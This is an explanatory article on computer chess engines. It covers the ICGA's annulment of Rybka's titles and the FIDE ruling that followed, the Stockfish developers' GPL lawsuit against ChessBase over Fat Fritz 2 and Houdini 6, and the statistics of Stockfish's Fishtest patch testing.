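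The latest version the panel examined was Rybka 2.3.2a, from June 2007. Levy told ChessBase that the ICGA had not analysed Rybka 3 and 4 in any depth, and argued that it would not have let those versions play had it discovered the earlier violations in time. The ICGA therefore annulled the titles from 2008 to 2010 without showing that the winning versions still contained anything from Fruit.

### Complaints about the panel

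Riis had a stake in the dispute, since he moderated the Rybka forum and his articles were published by ChessBase, which sold Rybka. But his complaints about the investigation were reasonable. Rybka's competitors could join the panel and vote. Williamson helped write the report, and HIARCS then inherited the 2008 title. Hyatt had long accused Rajlich in public, and posted as many as 71 messages on the Rybka forum in one day.

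Levy answered most of these points in a reply (ICGA, 2012) and in the ChessBase interview. He said that few people outside elite chess programming could judge the evidence. By his count, at most three of the 16 voters were active competitors, and the other 13 had also found against Rajlich. Outsiders could not check this count because the ICGA kept the voters' names secret, except for that of Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. Levy also gave conflicting accounts of when the panel voted. In the January reply he wrote that it voted when the report was complete, but in the February interview he said that the secretaries wrote the report after the vote. The order matters because Riis believed that the side-by-side columns had misled the voters. Levy said that they had all the evidence in front of them either way.

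Rajlich did little to defend himself. Levy wrote to him six times between February and June 2011, and Rajlich also declined to join the panel. On 4 February he answered in a few lines, reprinted in *FIDE Rules on ICGA* (2015), a thread on the Open Chess forum. "I used lots of ideas from Fruit, as I have mentioned many times," he wrote, but he said the source code was original and the supposed Rybka code was "just someone's imagination". In May he added that the rule's phrase about derived code was vague and did not apply to Rybka. Riis thought Rajlich had no reason to answer people he did not trust. Levy replied that Rajlich could not complain of being unheard after ignoring six invitations.

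### Copying, translating and borrowing ideas

Much of the argument came from using one word, "copying", for three different things.

The evidence supports the claim that the early version of Rybka contained code pasted or retyped from Crafty, but not that Rybka copied Fruit's code this way. Levy told ChessBase that the case was "not an issue about verbatim copying".

A programmer can also translate code, following another engine step by step while writing each step in a new form. Fruit stored the board as a list of squares and their contents, while Rybka used bitboards, 64-bit numbers in which each bit stands for one square. Fruit's evaluation code therefore had to be rewritten to work in Rybka, and Levy held that the result was still a derivative. Hyatt argued similarly on the Open Chess forum that the rule forbade using another engine as a template, with its code open in one window and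 the new code in another. Translation is the best explanation of the matching evaluations in versions 1.0 Beta to 2.3.2a, but without Rybka's source code nobody can tell whether Rajlich followed Fruit line by line or studied it and then wrote his own version of the same formulas.

Finally, a programmer can reuse an idea, such as a way of measuring king safety. Copyright does not protect ideas. Rajlich admitted reusing them, and almost all other programmers reused them too.

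Krzysztof Siewicz, a specialist in free software law whom van den Herik and colleagues consulted, thought that if Rajlich had used Fruit's code as the panel described, Rajlich had broken the GPL and probably infringed copyright as well. Two engines might also play alike because their programmers had separately written the same algorithm, which is legal. But the ICGA could set a stricter standard than the law and demand credit even for ideas. Van den Herik and colleagues read "derived" more narrowly, as the direct translation or re-expression of code.

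The rule never set a threshold for how much copied code would break it. ChessBase asked whether taking six lines, or 200, would count. Levy said that copying a whole procedure for evaluating pawns was too much, but that nobody would notice a single clever line. Rajlich would have had to name Letouzey and get his permission, and even then the ICGA would have admitted only one engine built from Fruit. The ICGA did sometimes allow engines that used other people's code. GridChess, which shared third place in 2007 after the annulments, used Crafty and Toga II, and the ICGA asked Hyatt and Letouzey for their consent.

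### The FIDE ruling

Rajlich and Chris Whittington, a programmer who supported him, complained to FIDE, the international chess federation, which recorded the complaint as case 2/2012 (FIDE, 2012). In *Ethics and Cheating* (2013), the blog Chess for All Ages reported that FIDE's Ethics Commission had agreed to hear it as an alleged breach of officials' duty to act impartially and responsibly. The commission decided the case in 2014. The parties received the decision around April 2015 and were allowed to publish only extracts.

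According to the extract in Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015), the commission found that the ICGA had violated FIDE's code of ethics by imposing the lifetime ban without "a clear statutory basis" or sufficient procedural guarantees for Rajlich. The commission gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes.

The other extracts favoured the ICGA. Williamson posted some of them in *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint* (2015), a TalkChess thread. The commission found no evidence that members of the ICGA's executive committee were biased. It also decided that only the ICGA could interpret its own tournament rules, so it dismissed the complaint about the disqualification. It therefore never considered whether Rybka derived from Fruit, and it let the annulment of Rybka's titles stand.

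Supporters of both sides said the ruling favored them. Hyatt argued in the same thread that the commission objected only to the ICGA's failure to list the ban as a possible penalty, not to its length. Without such a list, he said, FIDE's own three-year limit applied. The ICGA had listed its sanctions, including bans of any length, but only in a charter it wrote for the 2011 investigation, after the disputed tournaments.

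### Comparing engines by their moves

Riis thought the panel should also have compared how the engines played. Don Dailey had written a tool that ran engines on a large set of positions and recorded how often two of them chose the same move. Kai Laskos, a TalkChess member with statistical training, ran it on many engines and used a clustering program to group them by similarity. The chart in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)* (Riis, 2012) shows Strelka 2.0 right next to Rybka 1.0 Beta, as expected of a clone. It groups the engines Loop and Onno with Toga, a Fruit derivative, but leaves Rybka 1.0 Beta outside that group. Ballicora used more data and found that Rybka was no closer to Fruit than unrelated engines were.

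Riis gives no error rates for these tests, and nobody seems to have measured how often they would flag two independent engines or miss a clone whose author had changed the weights. Both mistakes are likely. Van den Herik and colleagues note that engines may agree because a position has only one good move. Programmers also tuned their engines to play like stronger ones, sometimes over millions of games, which makes moves more alike without any copying of code. Riis also accepted that an engine containing copied code could play less like its source than one that had taken only ideas. The tests are therefore good evidence that Rybka did not play like Fruit, but weak evidence about where its evaluation came from.

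In 2009 Paolo Ciancarini and Gian Piero Favini proposed comparing source code instead, with software that universities use to catch plagiarism in student assignments. The software would score the similarity of each part of the engines separately, including search and evaluation, and people would examine any parts it flagged. Van den Herik and colleagues hoped that automatic checks like this would deter cheats. But the method needs the source code of both engines, and nobody had it for Rybka 1.0 Beta.

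### Originality rules since Rybka

At a meeting during the 2011 championship, several participating programmers argued for a looser rule, under which it would be enough to credit the original authors and add something of value. The ICGA rewrote Rule 2 along these lines in 2013. Engines may now include other people's code and data if the entrants have a legal right to use them and name the other developers they know of. The director can exclude an undeclared derivative if it is close enough to be unfair competition. Entrants must also hand over their source code and compiled program on demand, and keep the source for a year after the event. For the 2013 championship, the ICGA sent each entrant the list of applicants and gave them about two weeks to object to suspected clones.

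A programmer pointed out in the TalkChess thread that the new wording seemed to let anyone enter a modified Stockfish by listing its authors, whether or not they agreed. Stockfish's original developers had refused to take part. H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, saw little harm in someone else entering it, because it was becoming a collective project. Others objected that the ICGA event was a contest between programmers, and that publishing code under the GPL did not mean agreeing to compete.

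The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), one of the two leading engine championships today, avoided that problem. Its organiser chose the engines and ran them himself, so it was a contest between programs, and authors did not have to travel or enter. He still left out engines whose authors asked him to. Many of the strongest engines stopped competing in the ICGA's event. According to Riis, none of the seven highest-rated engines on a leading rating list played in 2011, although Hyatt said that attendance had been falling since the 1980s because taking part took time and money.

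Programmers also became more open about what they borrowed. Robert Houdart wrote on his website that his engine Houdini owed much of its strength to ideas from Stockfish and Ippolit. Rajlich said Ippolit was a disassembled and altered Rybka 3.

Machine learning makes it harder to say what counts as a derivative. Van den Herik and colleagues asked whether an engine would be "derived" if it learned to imitate a rival without using any of the rival's code. Under their narrow reading of the word, it would not.

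## Enforcing an open licence: Stockfish against ChessBase

The ICGA could take away Rybka's titles, but it had no power over its sale. Programmers who publish an engine under a copyleft licence can sue a seller who breaks the licence's terms. In July 2021 Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, two leading developers of Stockfish, sued ChessBase, which had also sold Rybka. ChessBase settled in November 2022 and agreed not to distribute Stockfish for a year.

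### How Stockfish is run

Stockfish exists because Romstad published his engine Glaurung under the GPL, which left Marco Costalba free to develop his own version from Glaurung 2.1 in 2008. Early the next year the project absorbed Smaug, Joona Kiiski's version of Glaurung, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish*. Romstad and Kiiski both joined Costalba. Romstad is Norwegian and Costalba Italian, and the name refers to the dried fish that Norway has long exported to Italy.

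Costalba was the maintainer, who decides which changes go into the official version. He resigned in 2014, in a message that a TalkChess member copied into *Marco steps down as Stockfish maintainer* (2014). He was tired of "long and annoying discussions" whenever a patch passed its tests, and would never accept a policy of applying everything that passed. Some contributors wanted that policy. One argued that a patch that made the engine stronger should go in at once, since somebody could simplify the code later. Another complained that Costalba held new code to a stricter standard than removals.

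Costalba asked the other developers to copy his code and carry on without him. One member predicted dozens of rival versions, each claiming to be the official one, and pointed out that only the official version could use Fishtest, the project's public testing system. Gary Linscott responded by creating a new repository on GitHub, a website for sharing source code, under an organisation's account instead of one person's. According to Zulli's *Stockfish Status Report*, Linscott, Kiiski and Lucas Braesch then took over as maintainers.

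Six people now own that account, including Costalba and Linscott, and three of them are active maintainers. Stockfish's *Governance and responsibilities* also shows who looks after Fishtest, the network training code and the website. It lists only individuals, not companies or foundations. Copyright in the code belongs to the people who wrote it, so any lawsuit had to come from individual programmers. Stockfish named about 180 authors in 2021, according to *Fat Fritz II and Stockfish*, an article on Chess.com.

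### What the GPL requires of a seller

Anyone may sell Stockfish, or a changed version of it, at any price. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) requires the seller to give buyers the source code, the licence text and the freedoms that copyleft guarantees, and to mark a modified version as changed. Buyers may copy the program and give it away.

A seller who breaks these conditions loses the licence automatically, and any further sale infringes copyright. Section 8 of the licence offers two ways back:

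- If the seller stops all violations, the licence returns provisionally. It becomes permanent again unless the copyright holder notifies the seller of the violation within 60 days.
- If the seller has never had a notice from that copyright holder before, for any program, and corrects the violation within 30 days of receiving it, the licence returns permanently.

Otherwise the copyright holder can end the licence for good. In *Stockfish* (2021), a TalkChess thread about the lawsuit, Nickolas Reynolds asked how this could be possible when a free licence offers the software to anyone who complies. Under the last sentence of section 8, people who have permanently lost their rights "do not qualify to receive new licenses" for the same material, so downloading a fresh copy does not help them. Their customers keep the rights they already have.

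### Fat Fritz 2

ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2 in February 2021 for €99.90. Albert Silver had taken Stockfish and replaced its evaluation network with a larger one he had trained. Stockfish's maintainer, VandeVondele, wrote in *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* that the only other changes were a few lines covering the engine's name, list of authors and some settings. ChessBase advertised the product as the new number one engine, and its interview with Silver described him as starting "almost completely from scratch".

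Silver had done something similar with Leela Chess Zero, according to *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, which the Stockfish and Leela teams published jointly with Lichess, a free non-profit chess server. In 2018 he entered Leela in TCEC under the name DeusX, with a network he had trained using the project's own tools. A year later ChessBase sold an updated version as Fat Fritz for €79.90.

Matthias Wüllenweber, ChessBase's co-founder, said in Lichess' *Full Matthias Wüllenweber Interview* that he had described the plan for the first Fat Fritz to a leading Leela developer and would have dropped it if the team had objected. He regretted not doing the same with Stockfish, and called the marketing of Fat Fritz 2 "overzealous boasting". He still thought the network was original and valuable, because Silver had spent nearly a year on it and had relied more on existing games than on self-play.

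Wüllenweber's contract with Silver allowed publication only if the new network beat Stockfish 12 in matches. "You can't beat something if you clone it," he said. But according to the joint statement, Fat Fritz 2 used a newer version of Stockfish than the one it had to beat. Stockfish's own improvements could therefore have won the match. In independent tests, Fat Fritz 2 was weaker than the version of Stockfish it was built from.

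The GPL allows anyone to sell even an exact copy of a program, so neither strength nor originality mattered. ChessBase violated the licence by supplying neither its text nor the source code. After the Stockfish team complained, Silver's side released the source code but not the network's weights. ChessBase then replaced the product with Fat Fritz 2 SE, which came with the licence text, source code and what appeared to be a different, weaker network.

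Wüllenweber told Lichess that the original release was "a clear violation" but that ChessBase had fixed it within days. He pointed out that ChessBase had stated on the packaging from the start that the engine was based on Stockfish. The Stockfish team's first practical response was to release new versions more often, beginning with Stockfish 13 that month, so that users had less reason to pay for a copy of a recent development version.

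### Houdini 6 and the end of the licence

The Stockfish team sent ChessBase two legal letters, according to Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*. In the first, sent soon after Fat Fritz 2 came out, the team asked the company to meet the licence terms for that product and for anything else containing Stockfish code. The second, sent six weeks later, concerned Houdini 6, Robert Houdart's engine, which ChessBase had sold since 2017. In it, the team said ChessBase had permanently lost its licence because of repeated violations.

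The order of the letters mattered because ChessBase had a right to a 30-day grace period only after its first notice, and that period had ended by the time the second letter arrived. If Houdini contained Stockfish code, the company had not stopped all its violations in time.

Someone had anonymously posted Houdini's purported source code on GitHub. A Lichess developer who examined it found more than 1,000 lines that were plainly the same as Stockfish's, along with copied comments that mentioned Stockfish and Glaurung. The investigators of Rybka had no such evidence because they had only the compiled program. The Stockfish team also had to connect the leaked code to the product that ChessBase sold, so it gave the court evidence that the code, once compiled, behaved like the commercial Houdini.

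Wüllenweber gave the same defence that Rajlich had given for Rybka. He said the two engines shared ideas, but that Houdart had expressed them in his own words, and that nobody could move code from one engine to another without understanding and adapting all of it. He found it ironic that ChessBase was defending the code of an outside programmer with whom it had no exclusive deal.

Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* acknowledged that by July 2021 ChessBase had recalled the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and stopped selling Houdini 6. But ChessBase still sold Fat Fritz 2 SE, and the Stockfish team argued that it no longer had the right to distribute Stockfish in any form. Romstad and Nicolet filed suit in the District Court Munich I. In his first public reaction, Wüllenweber apologised for belittling Stockfish and predicted that ChessBase would win (Doggers, *Stockfish Developers Sue Chessbase Claiming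 Copyright Violation*). A year later he said he would not simply give up Stockfish, because competitors also made money from it and the team had singled out ChessBase.

### The hearing and the settlement

The court heard the case on 4 July 2022. German civil judges often discuss a case informally with both sides before ruling, and Judge Elke Schwager gave her views without issuing a judgment. Lichess, which uses Stockfish and openly supported the suit, sent a developer to watch. He reported that Schwager was convinced Houdini came from Stockfish and told ChessBase to prove otherwise. She also accepted that the developers could end the company's licence. VandeVondele concluded from the hearing that a few copyright holders could end a licence without the other authors.

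The judge was mainly unsure how far a ban should reach. A court order has to be clear enough for a bailiff to enforce, and Stockfish's code changes all the time. VandeVondele said the team still had to work out which versions and code the termination covered. The judge urged both sides to settle and set another hearing for March 2023 in case they failed.

They settled in November 2022. Stockfish published the agreement, in which ChessBase acknowledged that both products had violated the licence. Doggers, in *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*, gives most of the other terms:

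- ChessBase may not distribute Stockfish, changed or unchanged, for a year. Afterwards it gets its licence back.
- It must appoint a Free Software Compliance Officer and list its products that contain open source software on a public website, with source code where the licences require it.
- It must put notices on its web pages about Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6, and mention Stockfish when it advertises later products that use the engine.
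- Any claims it makes about playing strength must be truthful, provable and based on current versions.
- Networks it offers for use with Stockfish must be under the GPL or a compatible licence.
- If it breaks the agreement, it must pay a penalty to the Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity.

The ban ran until 7 November 2023, and each side paid its own legal costs, according to ChessTech's *Chessbase won't have Stockfish for a year* (2022). Customers who had already bought the engines could keep them. The timing hurt ChessBase, which was about to release ChessBase 17 for the holiday season. Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase* noted that the program could not include the strongest engine available. The agreement named the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that enforces copyleft licences, to check and approve ChessBase's future source code releases.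 Software Freedom Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022) described ongoing compliance as the most important part of such cases. This arrangement also meant that Stockfish's volunteer developers did not have to inspect every release themselves.

The Stockfish team asked for no damages and described its members as "unpaid hobbyists that all prefer coding over litigating". They won about as much as the licence could give them, and some things beyond it. For example, the GPL does not regulate advertising, so the team had to negotiate for the promise of honest comparisons.

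Their success also depended on unusual advantages. Stockfish was famous enough to attract donations and free advice, and a specialist lawyer took the case. The defendant, ChessBase, was an established company in the same country as the court and admitted violating the licence with Fat Fritz 2. It is much harder to act against a seller who hides the origin of the code, as happened with Houdini. ChessBase had sold Houdini for more than three years before the second letter, and the main evidence came from an anonymous leak.

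Because the case ended without a judgment, it set no legal precedent. The judge's remarks suggest that two authors of a large project can end a seller's licence, but other courts need not agree. The case is better evidence that a small group of volunteers can make a company change its behaviour than that a court would order the change.

### Does the licence on the code cover the network?

The dispute also left open whether ChessBase had to publish the weights of Silver's network. VandeVondele argued that the GPL covers everything needed to build the program. In the original release, the 40-megabyte network was embedded in the engine's program file, so nobody could rebuild the same engine without it.

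Heather Meeker, an American lawyer who specialises in open source licences, told Drukarev (2021), in *Stockfish vs. ChessBase and What it Means for GPL v3*, that network weights lie between code and data. The Free Software Foundation holds that all code linked into a GPL program must be under the GPL. The software industry generally accepts this position, but courts have not thoroughly tested it. Meeker thought that extending it to weights was "tenuous", because an engine usually treats its network as data.

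How the engine receives the network may therefore matter. ifrOSS, a German institute for free software law, says in *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?* that deciding which components are independent is a judgment call, but that two programs exchanging data through files do not normally become one work. That would favour keeping the network in a separate file over embedding it in the engine, although an engine that cannot evaluate positions without the file depends on it heavily. ChessBase separated the network from the engine after the complaint. The settlement covers both arrangements but binds only ChessBase.

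Even if the GPL applies, it is unclear what would count as a network's source code. The licence defines source code as the preferred form of a work for modifying it. Programmers can continue training from the weights alone, but they also need the data and the training program to repeat or redesign the training.

Copyright may not cover the weights at all. Chess programmers argued about this in a TalkChess thread, *Are neural nets (the weights file) copyrightable?* (Treat, 2021). Dann Corbit thought that a network had no originality if its maker just left engines running to produce it, but might have some if a person had carefully chosen the training games. Andrew Grant, who writes the engine Ethereal, replied that choosing the settings for those engines was just as creative. H. G. Muller sided with Corbit and compared a network to a book of selected games, which has copyright protection even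 though the individual games do not. Corbit admitted that none of them was a lawyer. Without copyright, the Stockfish team would have had no claim on Silver's weights, but ChessBase could not have used copyright to stop others from copying them either.

Projects that wanted people to reuse their work chose licences that avoided the question. The Stockfish team releases its code under the GPL and its networks under CC0, according to the copyright notes in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Under CC0, authors give up their rights as far as the law allows. Dietrich Kappe, who trains chess networks, also chose CC0 for those built into the GPL engine Toga III. For his other networks he chose a licence that forbids sharing altered versions. That licence is incompatible with the GPL, so nobody may distribute a GPL engine with those networks built in.

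| Work | Licence | What someone who shares it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's code | GPL, version 3 or later | Provide the source code and pass on the same rights |
| Stockfish's networks | CC0 | Nothing |
| Leela Chess Zero's training data | Open Database License | Credit the source and share adapted databases on the same terms |
| Kappe's networks for Toga III | CC0 | Nothing |
| Kappe's other networks | Creative Commons BY-ND 4.0 | Credit him and share only unaltered copies |

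On 14 June 2021, four months after Fat Fritz 2 went on sale, Stockfish adopted a network trained on data from Leela Chess Zero, a rival project whose licence allowed this. The two teams had promised to work together on open engines, tools and data, and Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) called the network the first concrete result. The CC0 licence on Stockfish's networks lets a company retrain one for its own closed engine without giving anything back.

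## How Stockfish tests a change

Anyone can alter a copy of Stockfish, but the maintainers normally accept a change only after the altered engine has played tens of thousands of games against the current one. Volunteers' computers play these games through Fishtest, which Gary Linscott launched in 2013. The matches have to be long because a typical improvement adds only one or two Elo points, and a few hundred games are too few to distinguish a difference that small from luck.

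### One patch from submission to merge

In March 2026 a contributor changed how Stockfish searches the best line of play it has found so far. The new code stores that line and marks when the search is following it. The contributor's note and test results are in *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026), a page on Next Chess Move, a site that measures the strength of new Stockfish versions.

According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a programmer first copies the project's code on GitHub, edits the copy and compiles it. A built-in benchmark prints the number of positions the engine searched, which serves as a signature for that version. The programmer then enters the signature, the location of the code and a short description on the Fishtest website.

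Each volunteer's computer, or worker, downloads the source code of both versions, compiles them and plays a batch of games between them. It uploads results after every eight games, so a volunteer who shuts it down mid-batch loses about four games' work on average. The server manages the queue, calculates the statistics and stops a test once the result is clear. It also flags workers whose results differ too much from the rest.

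A patch faces a short test and then a long one. In the short test each engine has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds a move, and in the long test it has 60 seconds plus 0.6. The short test weeds out most bad ideas cheaply. The long test checks that the gain holds up when the engines search deeper. The March patch passed both:

| Test | Games | Won | Lost | Drawn | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
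| Short | 63,776 | 16,679 | 16,323 | 30,774 | 1.9 |
| Long | 87,342 | 22,421 | 22,000 | 42,921 | 1.7 |

The patch scored 50.28% in the short test and 50.24% in the long one. Making the program about 1% faster would have had the same effect, according to the conversion in Stockfish's *Useful data*.

Going by the timings in Stockfish's FAQ for Fishtest volunteers, a short game lasts about half a minute on one processor core and a long one about three minutes. At that rate, testing the March patch took about 4,900 core-hours, or 25 days on a home computer with eight cores. By 2023 Fishtest could use tens of thousands of cores, and 10,000 of them working only on this patch would have finished in half an hour.

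After a patch passes both tests, its author opens a pull request, a request to merge the code into the official version, and other developers review it. Under the project's guidelines, passing the tests does not guarantee acceptance, and a complicated patch has to bring a larger benefit. The maintainers merged the March patch on the 18th.

The maintainers occasionally merge a patch that has failed a test. In *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025), Next Chess Move lists a change that passed the short test but lost 19,519 long games and won 19,423. Its author had also run both versions on 6,554 positions used to test how well engines find checkmates. The new version found 3,437 mates and the old one 3,337, which is presumably why the maintainers merged it.

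### The sequential test

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses after every batch of results and stops when the evidence for one over the other is strong enough, so the number of games is not fixed in advance.

For example, a test could compare the hypothesis that a patch is worth nothing with the hypothesis that it is worth 2 Elo. This example assumes that 60% of games end in draws and that games are independent. A patch worth nothing then wins 20% of games and loses 20%. For a patch worth 2 Elo, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 50.2878%, so it wins 20.2878% and loses 19.7122%.

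The test tracks how much more probable the results are under the 2-Elo hypothesis than under the 0-Elo one. A single win is 0.202878 / 0.20 = 1.0144 times as probable, a loss 0.9856 times, and a draw equally probable. For a series of games, these ratios multiply. It is easier to add their logarithms, and the total is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

LLR = 0.014289 × wins − 0.014496 × losses

Suppose we accept a 5% risk of passing a worthless patch and a 5% risk of rejecting one worth 2 Elo. The patch then passes when the likelihood ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19. The logarithm of the ratio starts at zero, and its thresholds are ±ln 19 = ±2.94, the figures that appear in Fishtest's results today.

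A series of games ends at the upper threshold when it is 19 times as probable for a 2-Elo patch as for a worthless one. A 2-Elo patch reaches that threshold 95% of the time, so a worthless patch reaches it 95 / 19 = 5% of the time.

The same numbers give the average length of a test. For a patch that is really worth 2 Elo, the average change in the LLR per game is

0.202878 × 0.014289 − 0.197122 × 0.014496 = 0.0000414

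The test ends at +2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. Dividing that by 0.0000414 gives about 64,000 games.

A patch worth 1 Elo lies halfway between the hypotheses, so the LLR has almost no tendency to rise or fall and drifts at random until it hits a threshold. In a random walk, the average squared distance from the start grows with each step by the average squared step size. Here 40% of games move the LLR by about 0.0144, so the squared step averages 0.4 × 0.0144² = 0.0000829 per game. Each threshold is 2.94 from the start, a squared distance of 8.67, so the test takes about 105,000 games on average.

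For a patch worth d Elo, the chance of passing is 1 / (1 + 19^(1−d)). Some values:

| True gain (Elo) | Chance of passing | Average games |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 35,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 64,000 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 89,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 105,000 |
| 1.5 | 81% | 89,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 64,000 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 35,000 |

A fixed-length match with the same two error rates would need about 131,000 games. The sequential test needs about half as many for patches whose strength matches either hypothesis, and far fewer for clearly good or bad ones. It works least well for patches worth about 1 Elo, which need the most games and have about an even chance of passing.

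Fishtest's present bounds look similar but use a different unit, normalised Elo. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists them, and contributors were still using the bounds for improvements in May 2026:

| Purpose | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, short test | 0 | 2 |
| Improvement, long test | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, both tests | −1.75 | 0.25 |

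A simplification removes or shortens code, so the test only has to show that it does little harm. Weaker engines use wider bounds because their authors can still find large improvements and don't need to detect tiny ones. The wiki suggests 0 to 5 for an engine in the top 200 and 0 to 10 for those below.

### Pairs of games and normalised Elo

The illustration treated games as independent, but Fishtest plays games in pairs and scores each pair as a unit. If a pair's opening strongly favours White, each engine will tend to win once. Counted separately, these games would be two noisy results, one for the patch and one against it, but the pair counts as a tie and shows no difference between the engines.

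A pair has five possible scores, so Fishtest's developers call this the pentanomial model. The pairs in the March patch's short test came out as follows:

| Patch's score in the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 169 |
| ½ | 7,441 |
| 1 | 16,377 |
| 1½ | 7,667 |
| 2 | 234 |

The totals of wins and losses imply that each side won one game in 8,544 of the tied pairs, more than a quarter of all pairs, and that both games were drawn in the other 7,833.

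The reduction in games depends on the variance, which measures how widely results scatter around their average, because the number of games a test needs is proportional to it. The variance is 0.129 per game if we treat the March games as independent, and 0.066 if we calculate it from the pairs. For a patch at either bound, a test between 0 and 2 ordinary Elo would take an average of 83,000 games at the first figure and 42,000 at the second.

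The saving used to be much smaller. In January 2019 Michel Van den Bergh, one of Fishtest's developers, and Kai Laskos, whose similarity chart featured in the Rybka dispute, measured a fall in variance of about 15% in a TalkChess thread, *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Michel and Laskos, 2019). They wondered whether lopsided openings caused it, or whether two closely related engines tended to play similar games from the same position. As an extreme case, Laskos noted that two identical engines that search a fixed number of positions play the same game twice, so every pair is tied. He also found that the effect shrank from 12% to 9% when he used only the most balanced openings, though he didn't trust the engine's judgment of which those were.

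Fishtest now uses deliberately unbalanced openings, which increase the saving and reduce draws. In Stockfish's own data from long games, Stockfish 17 tied 15% of its pairs with Stockfish 14 when the openings were unbalanced, and 62% when they came from a more even set of three-move openings. Its lead was 164 Elo with the unbalanced openings and 72 with the more even ones.

An Elo figure therefore depends on the openings as well as the engines, and bounds in ordinary Elo would make tests longer or shorter whenever the openings or the proportion of draws changed. Normalised Elo corrects for this by dividing the lead by the noise. For small differences,

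normalised Elo = ordinary Elo × 0.5 / σ

where σ is the standard deviation per game, the square root of the variance. Without draws, and with independent games, σ is 0.5 and the two scales agree. For the March patch σ was 0.256 in the short test, so its gain of 1.94 ordinary Elo was 3.8 normalised Elo.

According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the expected length of a test now depends only on the bounds. With bounds of 0 and 2 normalised Elo, it is about 160,000 games for a patch at either bound and about 262,000 for one midway between them. These numbers are larger than in the illustration because the bounds are closer together. At the March patch's noise level, 2 normalised Elo is only about 1 ordinary Elo. The March patch finished in 63,776 games because it did much better than the upper bound.

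Other tests take much longer. In February 2026, the short test of a change that simplified one formula took 517,472 games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422*, 2026). The simplified version lost 304 more games than it won but still passed, because a loss of 0.2 ordinary Elo was closer to the test's upper bound than to its lower one.

### Rules against fooling oneself

The 5% error rate applies to one properly run test of one idea. A contributor who kept testing variants could easily get a worthless patch accepted, so the project limits what contributors may do.

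Contributors may not stop a test early, except to fix a serious bug soon after the test starts. The sequential test accounts for constant checking of the results, but not for restarts. A worthless patch whose log-likelihood ratio (LLR) has fallen to −1.47, halfway to failing, has a 0.9% chance of passing if the test continues. If its author cancels the test and resubmits the patch, the chance returns to 5%.

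Each test should cover one idea, so that a useless change cannot pass because it was bundled with a good one. The guidelines call a patch of ten or more new lines a "hippopotamus" and ask contributors to look for a smaller version.

Contributors should also give up on an idea after four or five tries. If someone tests five worthless variants, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass the short test, and with 20 variants the chance is 64%. The long test would reject most of these false positives.

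An author can combine patches that failed with a positive or nearly positive score and test them together as a "union". A union can contain at most two patches, and each must be trivial, such as a change to one constant. A patch that adds or removes an idea must pass by itself.

Contributors could misuse the looser bounds for simplifications, because almost any harmless patch would pass. Anyone who wants to use them for something else, such as a bug fix, must ask first. The guidelines say this is to stop these tests from becoming people's "preferred toy".

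Stockfish's code also contains many constants, and trying one value after another would quickly exceed the limit on tries. Fishtest instead tunes them with a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Suppose a constant is 100 and the variation is 10. A worker plays two games between an engine that uses 90 and one that uses 110. If the 110 engine wins the pair, the constant moves up by a small fraction of the variation. If it loses, the constant moves down, and if the two tie, it stays the same. Over thousands of games the random movements mostly cancel and the useful ones add up. The method can adjust many constants at once, and its steps get smaller as the run goes on. The tuned values must then pass sequential tests like any other patch. In May 2026 a set of constants tuned for very long games passed two of these tests, after 78,172 and 44,360 games.

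### Why the measured gains add up to too much

The Stockfish team regularly plays the current version against a fixed earlier release. The gain in these matches is usually smaller than the sum of the gains measured for each accepted patch. The main cause is selection bias, since a patch is more likely to pass when luck inflates its test results.

In the illustration with bounds of 0 and 2 Elo, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) rises only while the patch is scoring better than about 1 Elo. A patch that passes after N games must therefore have a measured gain of about 1 + 71,000 / N Elo, which is 3.4 Elo after 30,000 games and 1.7 after 105,000. The measured gain of a passing patch is always more than 1 Elo, even if the patch adds no strength.

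Suppose contributors submit 900 worthless patches and 100 worth 1 Elo each. About 45 of the worthless patches pass, along with 50 of the good ones. The true gains of these 95 patches add up to 50 Elo, but each has a measured gain of more than 1 Elo, so the measured gains add up to more than 95. A second test removes most of the worthless patches, but it inflates the measured gains of the remaining patches in the same way. The estimates would be unbiased only if they included the failed patches too.

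The choice of openings also biases the results, because a patch is more likely to pass if it happens to do well with the openings Fishtest uses, and it may do worse with others. If two accepted patches fix the same weakness, each can pass against the old version, but together they add less than the sum of their separate gains.

A disappointing result against the old release may also be due to chance. Fishtest's developers estimate that the difference between two such matches has an error of 2 to 3 Elo, which is more than most patches gain.

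### Are ideas or tests the bottleneck?

Linscott announced Fishtest on TalkChess in 2013. In the thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* (Hair, Maughan and Linscott), one member suggested that much of Houdini's success came from massive testing, as Rybka's had. Robert Houdart, Houdini's author, disagreed, calling such testing "a necessary evil, a tool" that anyone could afford, because two cheap servers could play 100,000 games a day. He said the hard part was thinking of improvements to search and evaluation, and that fine-tuning Stockfish would not gain much. Adam Hair agreed that nothing could replace the art of noticing a missing idea.

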